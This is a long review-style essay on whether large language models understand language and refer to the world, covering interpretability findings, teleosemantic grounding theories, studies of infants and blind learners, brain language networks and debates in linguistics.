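Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how features activate one another between a prompt and an answer in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*,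 Anthropic's summary for general readers. A stored association between Dallas and Austin, which often appear together in text, can't explain that change.

Claude also uses some of the same features for different languages. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found shared features for smallness and opposites, along with others specific to each language. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes replacing the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", after which the model answered "little" instead of "large". The shared features were more prominent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. This is some of the best evidence against the patchwork account, because habits about which English words follow which couldn't produce the right word in French. But a feature for smallness might represent only how people use a group of words,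 not the sizes of things.

The evidence from arithmetic is more mixed. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses several calculations at once. One roughly estimates the total at around 92, while another works out that the total must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, Claude describes adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It has learned from text how people explain addition, and has separately learned to add. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer, even if the answer is right.

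All these findings come from selected prompts. They show that a production model sometimes answers using representations that its researchers can identify and change, but they do not show how often this happens.

### Conceptual, state-of-the-world and principled understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to argue that language models understand some things. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a system connects.

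Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Someone with a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge recognises it from a photograph, a description or its name. Claude's feature for the bridge similarly connects different appearances of it, and the features shared across languages are further evidence of such connections. Many theories also require that a concept can be misapplied. Beckmann and Queloz cite the view that training gives a feature the function of representing a particular thing, so its activation for anything else would be a mistake.

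State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas. Budding describes experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues that edit such a fact inside a model. In Budding's example, the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, and the model then writes that someone walking to the tower will pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edit also changes related answers, which would be surprising if the model had only stored a string of words. Facts like these stay fixed after training, but the world changes, and Beckmann and Queloz use Othello-GPT as their example of a model that tracks a changing state. They warn that a small board with complete information is very different from the wider world.

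Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. The main evidence for it comes from a small transformer that Nanda and others trained to add numbers on a loop of 113, as hours go round a clock. On this loop, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right.

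The researchers worked out what had changed. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle, so that 113 steps make a full circle. To add two angles, *A* and *B*, it used an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* × cos *B* − sin *A* × sin *B*

It then gave each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but on a single circle its neighbours score almost as much. For 55 + 71, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998. The network solved this by adding up the scores from five circles that turn at different speeds, since only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. On a circle that turns 40 times as fast, for example, 14 scores −0.61. The wrong answer 30 scores 0.99 there, but only 0.59 on the slow circle.

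This is very strong evidence that training can produce a general method and not just a table of answers. But it comes from a one-layer network trained on one task, and the researchers had to penalise large parameters during training to produce the change. The evidence for principled understanding in production models is weaker. Claude's method for 36 + 59 generalises to other sums, but it looks more like a set of useful tricks than one principle.

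Beckmann and Queloz accept this, and describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, Claude uses one path that makes every sport more probable and another that links Jordan to basketball. Sometimes a worse mechanism determines the answer. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly handles arguments of the form "All A are B, all B are C, so some A are C", yet models are less likely to accept a valid argument of this kind if it contains the claim that apples are institutions, because the meaning of the words interferes with the logic. Since a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it, Beckmann and Queloz think models deserve less trust than a person who answers equally well.

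### Whether representation is enough

One objection is that a system can represent something, and use the representation, without understanding it. A weather simulation, for example, passes the same test as Othello-GPT, because if a meteorologist changes its air pressure values, the forecast changes in the right way.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a related objection about the jet stream, the band of fast wind high in the atmosphere. A climate model may have no variable for the jet stream, but someone with the right knowledge could still find it in the model's output. A sceptic could say that the Othello board is present in the network only in this sense. Beckmann and Queloz reply that linear probes can read the board, that its layout partly matches the real one, and that editing it changes the network's moves. This is a good answer to the claim that the board isn't really represented, but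 it doesn't address the case of air pressure, which a weather simulation represents explicitly.

Their account of principles has a similar problem. A pocket calculator also applies a general method of addition to numbers it has never received before. The small transformer discovered its method during training, while an engineer built the calculator's. This difference doesn't seem to matter much, because a pupil who learns a rule from a teacher can understand it as well as one who discovers it alone.

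A better reply is that understanding depends on how widely a system can use what it represents. A calculator's sums don't connect to anything else, and a weather simulation can't use its air pressures to advise someone whether to take a ferry. Claude's features for Texas can contribute to answers about capitals, history or barbecue, in several languages. On this view understanding comes in degrees, and a weather simulation has so little that calling it understanding is misleading. People judge one another in a similar way. A student who can use a formula only in the exercises at the end of the chapter hasn't understood it very well. This view also makes Vafa's results more important, because they suggest that a network may have a representation and be unable to use it for a new task.

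People who agree with Searle will not accept these findings as evidence of understanding, because a representation that a program uses widely is still part of a program. But the findings weaken the claim that language models contain only statistics about strings of words, a claim many people had taken as a reason to deny that the models understand.

These findings do not settle how an internal model connects to what it represents. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies a theory of understanding to Othello-GPT and includes "bridge principles" that link the network to the game, such as the convention that each token stands for a particular square. People can stipulate this link in Othello because any set of objects with the same pattern of moves would be the same game, but whether a real bridge is closed does not depend on convention.

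## Whether training beyond text connects words to the world

Bender and Koller's argument is about systems that learn only by predicting text, and *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* also assumes that language models train on nothing else. Few people now use such systems. Today's chatbots and agents have usually been trained further on example dialogues, human ratings and checked answers, and many also process images and sound or run programs. If any of this connects a model's words to things other than words, the argument about text could be correct and still not apply to the systems people use.

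### What each later stage adds

After pretraining, developers usually start with example dialogues. Each pairs an instruction with a good response, and the model learns to predict the response. These dialogues are just more text. They show what would satisfy a request, but the model learns this much as it learns that a summary follows "tl;dr".

Human ratings usually come next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Williams describes it, reviewers choose which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second network to predict the reviewers' preferences, and its scores then serve as rewards for the language model. The reviewers are judging text, but their judgement about a question such as the capital of Australia depends partly on Australia if they look up the answer before choosing, rather than just picking the response that reads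 better.

For some tasks, a program can judge the model's output. In mathematics it can compare the model's final answer with a known one, and in programming it can run the model's code against a set of tests. These are also judgements about text, but a confident style doesn't affect them. With code, the reward also depends on an event outside the text, because the computer has to execute the code. A model trained this way gets the information that Bender and Koller withheld in their Java test.

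Images and sound come from the world more directly than descriptions do, since a camera records light from the objects in front of it. But the network receives a picture as lists of numbers, just as it receives tokens. Sceptics therefore see an image as one more encoded input, which is how Searle treated the camera images in his imagined robot.

A model with tools can act and receive the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", a program that builds the model's prompts, passes its commands to tools and returns the results. Suppose a user gives an agent a file of road works and asks how many bridges are closed. The agent replies that the file marks closures in a column named "closed" and runs a short program to count them. The program returns an error because the file has no such column. The agent then lists the columns, finds one named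 "status", corrects its claim and counts again.

The error message is text, but the file helped to cause it, and a different file might have produced no error. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning allows for this, since they count a file system among the things outside language that people talk about. The agent's connection to the bridges is much less direct. If the file is a month out of date, the corrected program will run without errors but may still give the wrong number.

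The error message affects what the model writes only while the message remains in the context, because this exchange doesn't change the model's parameters. But developers can also train a model on such tasks by rewarding the attempts that succeed. The contents of the files then affect the parameters, and so affect what the model does in later conversations.

### Five kinds of grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give the most detailed argument that later training can connect a model's states to the world. They start from Harnad's question of how symbols could mean something without a person to interpret them. A language model computes with vectors instead of symbols, so they ask whether any of its vectors are about things like dogs or rainstorms. They don't ask whether the model understands anything.

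They distinguish five things that people call grounding, which differ in what they connect a word or internal state to.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of "dog", as two people work out what they both mean |
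| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

They single out reference because the other four connect one representation to another. A database of facts about dogs, for example, consists of sentences, and something must give those sentences their meaning. An image stored in a network also needs something to give it meaning. Words like "and" may be an exception, because their meaning may just be the inferences they allow.

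This is a little unfair to Harnad, who wanted to connect the word "horse" to a detector that responds to actual horses, not just to a stored picture. According to Rhee, the published version of the article also counts direct contact between sense organs and the world as sensorimotor grounding, but denies that reference requires it. This is plausible, since the student Luke could refer to Peano after reading one sentence about him.

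### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière use teleosemantics to explain what reference requires. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. Every effect carries information about its cause, as smoke does about fire, but few effects represent anything. A representation can also be wrong. An optical illusion can make edge-detecting neurons in the visual cortex respond where there is no edge, and this would not be an error if the neurons represented whatever made them respond.

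Teleosemantics explains the mistake by appealing to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, since animals still have hearts only because pumping kept their ancestors alive. Likewise, the neurons' function is to detect edges because evolution favoured animals whose neurons did so. They misrepresent when they respond without an edge. Learning can also give a state a function during an animal's life.

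The published article, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), therefore sets two conditions for a system's internal states to refer:

1. They stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world.
2. A history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. People see bridges and write about them, so their writing carries information about bridges, and training passes some of it to the model. Williams objects in a footnote that people often mention things that are absent, past, imaginary or still to come, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. This is a good objection to treating a single word as a signal, the way smoke is a signal of fire. But patterns across many texts can still carry information about lasting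 facts, such as that coconuts grow on palms.

The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining selects states for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state can serve a further function by helping to predict tokens. Their clearest case is preference training. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and choose only by factual accuracy. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Suppose one of the model's internal states carries the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Training preserves or strengthens that state because the state leads to accurate answers, and those answers are accurate because of a fact about Australia.

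On this view, a model that sometimes makes up facts can still have states that refer to the world. A state whose function is to track capitals can misfire, as the neurons do in an illusion, and it then misrepresents a capital.

Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a procedure as "marginal" as preference training determined whether a model has intentionality, since pretraining is what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and reference are separate matters, since very simple animals have states that represent things and an impressive system might have none. The reply is fair, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the argument from preference training covers only the topics on which training rewarded accuracy.

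### Whether prediction can be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes meet the second condition. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a network that tracks the situation can predict text with fewer parameters than one that memorises descriptions. Training may favour the tracking network for that reason. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose record of the board affects its choice of moves. They think the record has the function of tracking the board because it made the network's predictions more accurate.

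Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can sometimes give a pretrained model a task about the world. In one experiment, researchers gave a model several colour words with their numerical values on a computer colour scale, then asked for the values of other colours. An answer is right only if its values match the colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that the examples may select among the network's patterns of activity while it processes the prompt, without changing any parameters.

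They limit the argument from pretraining to certain domains, and Othello shows why. Every game in the main training set was legal, so predicting the text almost always went together with getting the board right. Ordinary text, however, contains mistakes, lies and fiction, and pretraining rewards the probable continuation, such as "Warsaw" in Williams's example of Poland's capital, whether or not it is true.

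### Why a camera or a body may not be enough

On this account, training on images helps connect words to the world only if it selects states for carrying information about what the images show. The model CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions. Both carry information about the world, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that matching them gives CLIP's states the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching requires. Other models combine an image network with an already trained language model whose parameters stay fixed. Such a system keeps whatever reference its language model already had, but adding the image network gives it no more.

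Their doubt about CLIP seems too strong by their own standards. A state that responds to dogs would help CLIP match photographs of dogs with thousands of different captions, just as a record of the board helps Othello-GPT predict moves. If helping with prediction can give a state in Othello-GPT the function of tracking the board, helping with matching should be able to give a state in CLIP the function of tracking dogs. They could reply that CLIP may rely on something else that dog photographs share, such as grass in the background, but researchers can test this by changing the background.

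A different worry is that matching words with pictures covers very little of what people do with language. People also promise, refuse, joke and hint, and captioned photographs do little to teach these uses. This is a strong reason not to infer that a model has learned language as people have because it can caption pictures, but it doesn't show that the model's word "dog" fails to refer to dogs.

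The same question about training applies to robots. SayCan, a system from 2022, uses a language model to break a spoken request into simple steps that a robot can carry out. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, the robot can find a sponge, take it to the spill and wipe up the drink. But the language model got no further training on whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states refer to, however useful the robot is.

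Some newer systems are trained to control robots. RT-2's developers took a model that already processed images and text and trained it to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In a 2026 blog post about their article, Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which learn from images, language, the position of the robot's body and records of its movements. Such training keeps some of a model's internal states because they help the robot move things as intended. For example, a state that tracks a cup's position can persist because it helps the robot pick up the cup.

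### Whether the connection belongs to the raters

Sceptics deny that human ratings can connect a model's words to the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière propose. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that teleosemantics earned its credibility by explaining animals without language, whose internal states evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training, by contrast, selects a language model's states for producing adequate language. On Cojocariu's view, any connection this selection has to the world derives from the human raters.

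The connection to the world that a model borrows from its raters can still be real. A pupil who has never been to Australia can learn about Canberra from a teacher's corrections, and we still take the pupil's thoughts to be about Canberra. The objection is stronger if raters reward what sounds right. According to teleosemantics, a state's function depends on what explains its survival. If raters approve of confident wrong answers as readily as correct ones, the model's states survive training because they track what raters find convincing. Whether preference training connects a model to the world therefore depends on what raters reward, which may differ by topic. Programs that check sums or run code avoid this problem, but they cannot check most statements about bridges.

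*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects to teleosemantics more generally, arguing that selection can give a state content only if the rest of the system already uses the state in an organised way, so the theory doesn't explain how representation begins. The objection matters less here, since researchers can edit a particular state to show that later layers use it, as they did with Othello-GPT. Such an experiment shows how the network uses the state now, but not why training preserved it.

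Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of the appeal to history. If a new network's random starting parameters happened to match those of a fully trained chatbot exactly, it would respond to every prompt just as the chatbot does, but its states would refer to nothing because no training had selected them. Even a little further training would begin to change this. The example adapts the philosophical story of Swampman, an exact copy of a man created by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes Swampman as a challenge to theories that explain representation by evolutionary history.

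*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks whether language models could be just as successful without reference. This example implies that they could, since users would notice no difference between the two networks. Someone who finds this hard to accept could ignore a model's history and define a state's function by what it contributes to the tasks people now use the model for. But then what the state represents would depend on the users' purposes, and Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted meaning that doesn't depend on other people.

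Meeting the two conditions would also be little evidence of understanding, since a system can represent something without understanding it, as a weather simulation does. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and say that neurons can represent edges without understanding them.

### Profiles and degrees of reference

Rhee thinks this debate rests on too simple a picture of reference, in which one word is linked to one thing. "Paris" may come up in a conversation about capitals, the Louvre, the attacks of 2015 or a town in Texas. To use the word properly, a speaker must distinguish the French city from the Texan town, recognise Paris under other descriptions, accept corrections and draw suitable inferences. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and connections a "referential profile". People can't inspect one another's mental images, so they rely on such abilities to judge whether somebody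 is talking about Paris.

Rhee also describes how training could build part of a profile. At each step of pretraining, the model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training then pushes each score up or down in proportion to

(1 if the token really came next, otherwise 0) − (the probability the model gave it)

Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" a model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" a probability of 0.1. If "France" comes next, training pushes its score up in proportion to 0.4 and pushes the score for "Texas" down in proportion to 0.1. Sentences about Paris, Texas, change the scores differently. Over many sentences, these small changes add up across the network's parameters until the surrounding words determine which facts about which Paris affect the output.

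Rhee concludes that models, without human perception or understanding, may have a derivative kind of reference inherited from people's dealings with the world. The proposal explains better than a causal chain alone how a model could distinguish the two places. But it can't replace the chain, because a pattern of relations among words could fit more than one world. Rhee accepts this and traces the pattern back through the training text to people who have visited, mapped and governed Paris.

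Rhee doesn't provide a scale for comparing profiles. In *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025, revised 2026), Quigley and Maynard propose several measurements instead of a single verdict. An auditor first states what a system's symbols are supposed to mean, then measures how closely the system's interpretations of words and combinations match those meanings, and how much small disturbances change the interpretations. The auditor also records whether the system learned its mechanisms or a designer supplied them, whether a mechanism contributes to success now and, separately, whether training kept it for that reason.

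They tried this on an agent in a simple grid world. The agent interpreted individual symbols accurately but failed on a combination that the researchers had held back, even though combining its own interpretations by the stated rule would have worked. They found evidence that the mechanism they examined contributed to the agent's success, but couldn't establish that training had kept it for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition requires that training kept the mechanism for that reason, so it may not be easy to show that a system meets their conditions even in a tiny artificial world.

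It is less clear that these measurements show degrees of reference. Putnam's speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech has a weak grasp of the word "elm" but still uses it to refer only to elms. Quigley and Maynard's measurements may therefore be more useful for assessing how well a system has mastered a word than for deciding what the word refers to.

### The agent and the missing column

Each account describes the agent that looked for a column named "closed" differently. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the error message easily helps to meet the first condition, because it produces states that carry information about the file. Whether the agent meets the second condition depends on how the model was trained. If developers connected a finished model to a harness, the agent resembles SayCan, and the tools add no new reference unless the context itself can select among patterns of activity.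 If training rewarded the model for completing tasks on real files, states that track columns may have survived because of what the files contained. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether such content belongs to the model, to one part of the system or to the whole loop of acting and receiving results.

Cojocariu's objection that models borrow from raters is much weaker here, because nobody had to judge the agent's claim. The computer returned an error because of what was in the file. But Cojocariu sees grounding as something organisms achieve by dealing with things that matter to them, and it doesn't matter to the agent whether the column exists. That seems a better reason to deny that the agent cares about the file than to deny that it has information about it.

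On Rhee's view, the correction is evidence of a referential profile because the agent drops the wrong name, identifies the right column and continues to answer the question about the same closures. An audit like the one Quigley and Maynard propose could test this more strictly by sending the agent a false error message when the column does exist. An agent that checked the file and kept its original claim would be using information about the file, while one that always changed its answer after an error might have learned only that people revise their claims when something goes wrong.

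All of these tests concern the word "column". The agent's word "bridge" still depends on the people who compiled the file and on the text from pretraining. If the agent could also use a camera at the bridge, it could discover that the file was out of date. Developers could then reward it for describing the bridge correctly when the file was wrong.

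## Whether human understanding is the right standard

People on both sides of the dispute tend to measure machines against human understanding. Harnad focuses on how people come to understand, and wants a machine's words to be connected to the senses as people's words are. Lupyan judges models by whether they can do what people do with language. A machine might meet one standard and fail the other, so it matters which features of human understanding are essential to understanding and which are just how humans do it.

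### Learning from a person in the room

Bender and Koller cited research on infants to support their argument about text. Young babies can distinguish the speech sounds of every language, but between six and twelve months they get much worse at distinguishing foreign ones. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tried to reverse this decline in nine-month-old Americans from English-speaking homes. Over four weeks, ten babies had twelve 25-minute sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them, played with them and used their names. Eleven others had similar sessions in English.

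The researchers then played a repeated Mandarin syllable that sometimes changed to another, a difference that English doesn't use. Babies who turned their heads at the change saw a mechanical toy. The Mandarin group was right 65.7% of the time and the English group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies growing up in Taiwan. In a second experiment, other babies got the same speakers and material from a DVD, with or without pictures, and showed no sign of learning.

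But the recordings contained the same kind of speech as the live sessions, so the babies probably had enough information about the sounds. They failed to use it without a person engaging them, which is evidence about how babies learn rather than about what recordings contain. Infants do sometimes learn without live interaction. Kuhl and colleagues note that they can learn from sound alone when they hear only a few artificial syllables. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites studies in which infants regained sensitivity to faces of another race from videos, and to foreign musical rhythms from a CD. The Mandarin test also required babies only to hear a difference between two sounds, not to learn what any word meant.

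Research on joint attention, in which two people knowingly attend to the same thing, comes closer to meaning. In experiments by the psychologist Dare Baldwin in the early 1990s, an adult said a new word while looking at one toy and the child was looking at another. Toddlers of about 18 months connected the word with the toy the adult was looking at. Michael Tomasello and a colleague had an adult announce a search for "the toma", frown at several objects and then look pleased with another. Two-year-olds took that last object to be the toma. In both cases, the children used evidence of what the speaker had in mind, which is close to what Bender and Koller mean by recovering an intent from an expression.

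Exposure to language alone does not seem to be enough for a child to learn it. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* describes hearing children whose deaf parents tried unsuccessfully to teach them spoken English through television. A child hears only a few million words a year and has to work out which of the many things in view each new word refers to. Knowing where the speaker is looking makes this much easier. But a language model trains on trillions of words, and might get from them some of what a child gets by following a speaker's gaze. The infant studies can't show whether it does, because no child has been exposed to trillions of words of text.

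### Colour words without sight

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean their texture. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who did much better than Locke would have expected. When they told her to look, she held out her hands. When they asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she put it in her pocket. She also understood that sighted people could perceive colours but she couldn't.

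Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar 2,041 pairs of verbs were in meaning. The researchers compared each group's average ratings with those of a larger group of sighted people. For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the correlation was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. For verbs of light, such as "sparkle", it was 0.93 and 0.91. Both groups distinguished strong light from weak and steady light from intermittent, so "flash" resembled "blaze" in being strong and "twinkle" in being intermittent.

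Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that the blind participants were relying only on which words people use together, partly because such ratings predict how people do on other tasks, and partly because blind people also define these words well and use them sensibly in conversation. Models can also define words and use them in conversation, so anyone who accepts this argument for people but denies that models understand needs to explain the difference. Bedny and colleagues' other reason is that blind and sighted people use the same brain regions to draw inferences from sentences containing these verbs, which has no simple counterpart in a model.

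Blind people's knowledge of how things look is less even. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour, using cards with the animals' names. The table shows how well the two groups' sortings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also shows how easily sighted people put each feature into words, with a higher score when they used fewer words and agreed on them more.

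| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of describing |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The blind and sighted groups agreed least about colour, whereas they should have agreed most about it if blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but not what colour they are. Another explanation is that people seldom mention an animal's colour, though it is easy to name, because sighted listeners already know it.

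A later study by Kim's group distinguished knowing what colours things have from understanding why they have them. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as the usual colour of a banana, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They made similar distinctions for objects on an imaginary island, such as green gems used for power, which neither group could have seen.

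Some of this knowledge is available from patterns in text. In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) found that word statistics contain associations that many blind people share, such as red with hot and blue with cold. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects would have. The objects came in pairs, such as a book of fairy tales, where bright colours serve a purpose, and an instruction manual, where they don't.

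Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects like the fairy-tale book. One blind participant explained that colours grab children's attention, while a sighted one mentioned the books at home. GPT-4's explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", a phrase it had presumably learned from people who had seen manuals. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of individual blind participants, whose own correlation with a reference group of sighted people was 0.59.

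When Hauptman and colleagues looked at the difference within each pair, GPT-4's answers correlated with blind people's (0.6) but not reliably with sighted people's (0.23). The researchers interpret the overall pattern as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colours in partly different ways. It could equally mean that learners who rely on language resemble each other more than they resemble sighted people. Both readings are tentative because there were only 30 pairs.

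These studies show that people can learn a great deal from language about things they can't perceive. They don't show that language alone is enough, because people who are blind from birth can touch, hear and move, and they learn colour words from people they share a life with. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* reports that participants in an early study said they had learned about colours partly from "conversations about how to dress to please the sighted public". In Harnad's terms, blind people can learn colour words from the many words they have grounded through other senses, while a model with only text has no senses through which to ground its first words.

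The studies also bear on Harnad's view that understanding is partly a feeling. Someone born blind doesn't know what red looks like, but few people would conclude that a blind pedestrian doesn't understand "The light has turned red". If someone can understand a visual word without the visual experience, a model's lack of that experience doesn't by itself show that it fails to understand the word. A sceptic would have to make the much more general claim that understanding requires some kind of experience.

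### The brain's language network

Even in people, processing language seems to be partly separate from understanding what it describes. Brain scans show that a network of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes responds when people read, speak or listen to speech, but not when they do arithmetic, reason or listen to music. Severe damage to these areas can take away much of a person's language but leave their knowledge of the world intact.

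Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* that this network achieves only a shallow kind of understanding. It identifies words, works out how they fit together and produces a rough representation of the sentence's meaning, based on how people use the words. They compare the network to early language models such as GPT-2. Part of their evidence is that it responds as strongly to Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but nonsensical, as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog in the park. But two equally strong responses could carry different information, so this finding doesn't prove that the network is insensitive to whether a sentence makes sense.

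They propose that deep understanding requires the language network to pass information to other systems, a process they call exportation. Those systems build a model of the situation and connect it to what the person knows. For example, someone who reads that a man transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another might imagine him scraping it off with a knife or pressing the pieces together. Another of their examples, "More people have been to Russia than I have," sounds fine at first but makes no sense. A reader who doesn't notice this has understood the sentence only shallowly. The researchers suggest that shallow understanding is often enough for everyday conversation.

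The best evidence for exportation concerns thoughts about other minds. A region near the back of the right side of the brain responds strongly when people read about what a character believes, even if nobody asks them about it. It responds much less to similar stories that require an inference about a physical representation, such as a photograph. It also responds to silent films that make viewers think about what the characters have in mind, so it isn't part of the language network. The evidence is more preliminary for systems that handle physical objects and places. A 2004 study found that words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas at or near those that control the mouth, arm and leg, but researchers still disagree about when this happens and whether understanding requires it.

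Casto and colleagues acknowledge that some studies have found no exportation. They also acknowledge that activity in another system doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person may try to picture a confusing description and fail. They point out that researchers have no agreed behavioural measure of how deeply someone has understood a sentence. Without one, researchers can't test whether deep understanding ever occurs without exportation, so the proposal remains a hypothesis about people.

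The closest machine analogue would be a language model connected to separate systems for vision, physics or logic. An agent does something similar when it writes a program to count closed bridges, runs it and uses the result. But Casto and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained only on text can develop specialised parts of their own, and they leave open whether a machine needs separate modules.

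Researchers could look for exportation inside a single network by finding components that track the situation a sentence describes. In models that process both words and pictures, these components should respond to both. They should also affect the model's answers, and disabling them should impair reasoning about things such as people's beliefs while leaving grammar intact. Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge meets some of these criteria. If a network builds and uses representations of situations, it seems unimportant whether they are in a separate part of the network, as they are in the brain.

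### Whether models only analyse strings

In "How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models" (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2025), the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued that language models can teach linguists something about human language without replacing their theories. The journal invites experts to comment on its articles, and one of the most hostile replies was "Large language models are not about natural language" (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025).

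Bolhuis and colleagues call the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that a language model is a probabilistic device for analysing strings of words, much like Andrey Markov's 1913 analysis of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They describe human language as a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, with phrases inside phrases, and these structures determine meaning. Children develop it from little input and go through stages that models don't. Bolhuis and colleagues also compare the brain's 20 watts with the 70 megawatts that one data centre needs to run 100,000 chips. This difference in efficiency is large, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a system understands anything.

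Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings. Children receive language as a stream of sound, yet nobody infers that they can represent only sounds. Probabilities don't rule out hierarchy either, since a grammar can assign a probability to each rule for building a phrase. They say applying Chomsky's 1957 objection to modern models is like citing the Wright brothers' early flights to argue that jets can't cross the Atlantic.

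Experiments can test whether a particular network learns hierarchical structure. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that moved the first "is" would produce "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" In 2018 Tom McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained to form questions learned a rule based on word order, like the one behind this mistake. Futrell and Mahowald cite later work by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues in which networks trained on the same data with a different objective learned the hierarchical rule. They also cite experiments in which researchers find hierarchical structure inside models and change it to see how the output changes. Futrell and Mahowald concede that models sometimes get the structure wrong and don't always generalise as people do.

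Some tests of models are too hard for most people. In one example that Futrell and Mahowald criticise, "glart" is both a noun for a group of aliens and a word for the act of pleasing, and the model has to decide whether a sentence made up only of "glart" and "glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, weren't sure themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that the answer would depend on whether the verb took its subject and object in the same order as "please".

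### Impossible languages

Some linguists propose a different test. No known human language has a grammar rule that depends on counting words, such as one that puts "no" after the third word of every sentence. These linguists argue that if models learn languages with such rules as easily as real ones, studying the models reveals little about how people learn language.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and altered versions of it. In some versions they shuffled the words or reversed their order. In others they moved the verb's ending a fixed number of words along, so "He cleans his very messy room" became something like "He clean his very messy room -s". Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the study, report that every impossible version was harder for the models to learn than English.

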